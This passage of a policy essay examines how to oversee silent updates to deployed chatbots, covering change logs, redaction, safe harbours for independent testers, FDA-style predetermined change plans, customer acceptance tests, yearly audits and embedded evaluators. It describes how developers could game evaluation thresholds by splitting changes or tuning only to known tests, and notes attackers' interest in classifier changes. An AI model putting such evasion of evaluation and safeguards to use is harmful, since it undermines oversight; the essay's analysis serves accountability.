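Developers will object to the work involved, and Abraham and Bucknall accept that their proposal would raise compliance costs and reduce flexibility. OpenAI listed five changes to GPT-5.2 in 82 days, a rate of about 22 a year. If each change needed a 20-business-day evaluation, one team would need 440 business days to evaluate them all, and a year has only about 250. Logging 22 changes would take much less work, which is the best argument for different duties for different changes.

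But the component trigger applies to changes of any size. A developer might adjust its safety classifiers daily, and hundreds of trivial log entries would make the few important ones hard to find. Grouping minor adjustments into a monthly entry would probably fix this, as long as changes that users could notice were still dated individually.

Developers can also game thresholds by keeping scores steady on the tests they know count while the model's behaviour changes elsewhere. Abraham and Bucknall acknowledge this and suggest changing the tests regularly or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, though neither measure would prevent gaming completely.

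A developer could also divide one large change into several small ones. If the threshold were a five-point drop in a safety score, four updates that each lowered the score by four points would never reach it, even though the score would fall by 16 points in total. Regulators can prevent this by comparing each version with the last one that had a full evaluation, rather than the one just before it. The Code already works roughly this way, because a developer has to ask whether its original risk case still holds.

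Another objection is that a public log would help attackers, since someone trying to get round a cybersecurity classifier would like to know when and how it changed. Anthropic gave a similar reason for hiding one of Claude Fable 5's safeguards. The objection justifies withholding the details of a change, but not the fact that it happened. Evaluators could learn from an entry such as "cybersecurity classifier updated, 11 June" that older test results may no longer apply, and the entry would give attackers very little information.

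SB 53 lets developers redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow, and keep the full version for five years. A change log could follow the same rule, with the complete entries available to a regulator.

### Protection for independent testers

Disclosure is less useful if developers can stop outsiders from checking it. Six of the nine developers on the Silent Updates Scorecard have terms that could let them do so. Abraham and Bucknall therefore recommend a safe harbour, a legal protection for people who test models in good faith for governance, auditing or academic research. To qualify, testers might have to publish their methods, have no commercial purpose and notify the developer within a set period.

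A safe harbour that bans commercial purposes could exclude companies that sell monitoring services, even though they have a reason to test every day. If testers had to notify the developer beforehand, the developer could treat their requests differently, so testers should give notice after collecting the data. A safe harbour would protect testers from retaliation but wouldn't give them access to anything. It wouldn't bring back a retired model or reveal which snapshot a chatbot uses.

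The Code already has a narrower protection for independent evaluators. To support monitoring after release, signatories must give an adequate number of them free access to the most capable versions of their models, including those with the fewest safeguards, and to any available record of the models' reasoning. A model that qualifies as similarly safe or safer is exempt. Signatories may not retaliate against these evaluators for testing or publishing, as long as the evaluators follow rules on user data, public safety and responsible disclosure.

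That goes further than the proposed safe harbour on access, but it covers fewer people, because each developer sets the criteria for choosing evaluators. It also lets a developer delay publication for up to 30 business days after it learns of the findings, or longer in exceptional cases. Thirty business days is six weeks, more than half the median time between releases of OpenAI's top models.

### Approving changes in advance

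Abraham and Bucknall point out that aviation, pharmaceuticals and medical devices already have formal rules for disclosing and re-evaluating changes. The closest precedent is the US Food and Drug Administration's predetermined change control plan, which Congress wrote into law in 2022.

The maker of a medical device normally needs a new FDA review before making a significant change. To avoid repeated reviews, the maker can include a plan in its original application that describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test each one, and assesses the risks. If the FDA authorises the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application. Any other changes go through the normal process. For example, a plan could let the maker of software that looks for tumours in scans retrain it on images from new scanners, as long as its accuracy stayed above an agreed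 level.

The AI Act has a similar provision for high-risk systems that continue to learn after release. Changes that the provider planned and documented in the original assessment don't count as substantial modifications.

This could work well for a chatbot's settings. OpenAI might have gotten approval to vary default thinking time within a stated range, as long as scores on agreed tests stayed above a minimum. It could then have made its January 2026 cuts at the Standard and Light settings immediately. The accidental cut at the Extended setting would have been outside any sensible plan because nobody intended it, though OpenAI would still have had to notice it.

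A chatbot's new weights are much harder to approve in advance. A tumour detector has one job and a clear measure of success, while people use chatbots for almost anything. Developers often can't predict what new training will change, so they can promise a regulator little about the result. A plan can also only include tests that its writers thought of.

### Tests by the customer

Businesses can also protect themselves without a law. Chishti and colleagues suggest that a company write down what its application needs from a model, test each type of risk separately, and adopt an update only if it passes. In their example of a programming assistant, the model must pass more than 95% of its database tests, format every structured answer correctly, and produce no security violations.

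This approach addresses a problem that no regulator could, because a developer can't know that one customer's billing software will fail if an answer gains an extra line of text. But the approach doesn't give the customer control over updates. If the developer changes a model in place and offers no older snapshot, the customer can only rewrite its prompts or switch to another model.

Chishti and colleagues also acknowledge that they chose their pass marks by intuition, which is a problem because an unchanged model can fail by chance. Suppose such a model has a 97% probability of passing each of 100 independent tests. If it must score above 95%, it would fail about 18% of the time, so a company that tested daily would average more than one false alarm a week. A lower pass mark would reduce the false alarms but miss more real faults, and running more tests costs money.

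### Yearly audits and evaluators inside the company

An earlier version of California's SB 53 would have required annual outside audits from 2030, according to an analysis by the California State Assembly, but the state dropped that requirement. The analysis describes the bill as taking a "light-touch approach". Illinois's audits would start in 2028.

A yearly audit is too infrequent to check every version. OpenAI's median gap between top models is 75 days, and at that rate about five would come out between audits. One version of GPT-5.2 Instant lasted 21 days. If an auditor tested ChatGPT on one random day in a year, the chance of testing a version that lasted that long would be 21/365, or about 6%.

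An audit can still be useful if it covers the company's records for the whole year. The auditor could pick 20 changes at random from the internal deployment log and check whether the company tested, approved and disclosed each one as its framework required. It matters less if some versions have been retired, because the auditor is checking the company's decisions, not the models' behaviour. The audit would find problems late, but the company would know that an auditor might later examine any update it failed to disclose.

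Evaluators who work inside an AI company could check changes much sooner. In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both pledged to accept embedded outside evaluators. Anthropic has since said six METR staff will get access similar to its employees'. METR's November study at Anthropic measured how much AI had sped up the company's research, not whether the models customers use match the ones described in the system cards.

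If their access includes deployment records, embedded evaluators could compare the weights on the servers with those Anthropic tested, read the current system prompt and see when the router changed. Outsiders can't do any of this through an API. The evaluators could also confirm details that a developer had good reason to keep out of a public log.

But Anthropic releases and changes models too often for six people to examine every update in depth. The evaluators would have to prioritize, and automatic alerts from the deployment log would help them decide which updates to examine.

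The access also depends on a promise, and Anthropic or OpenAI could narrow the arrangement later. SB 53 requires a large developer to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved, but it doesn't require the developer to involve any. The Code requires access for independent evaluators, but it doesn't require companies to host them in their offices or let them see every deployment. Anthropic's redactions to METR's November study show how little of the evidence may reach the public. To provide a dependable check on updates, embedded evaluators would need a written right to see deployment records and to report publicly when a served model no longer matches its published evaluation.
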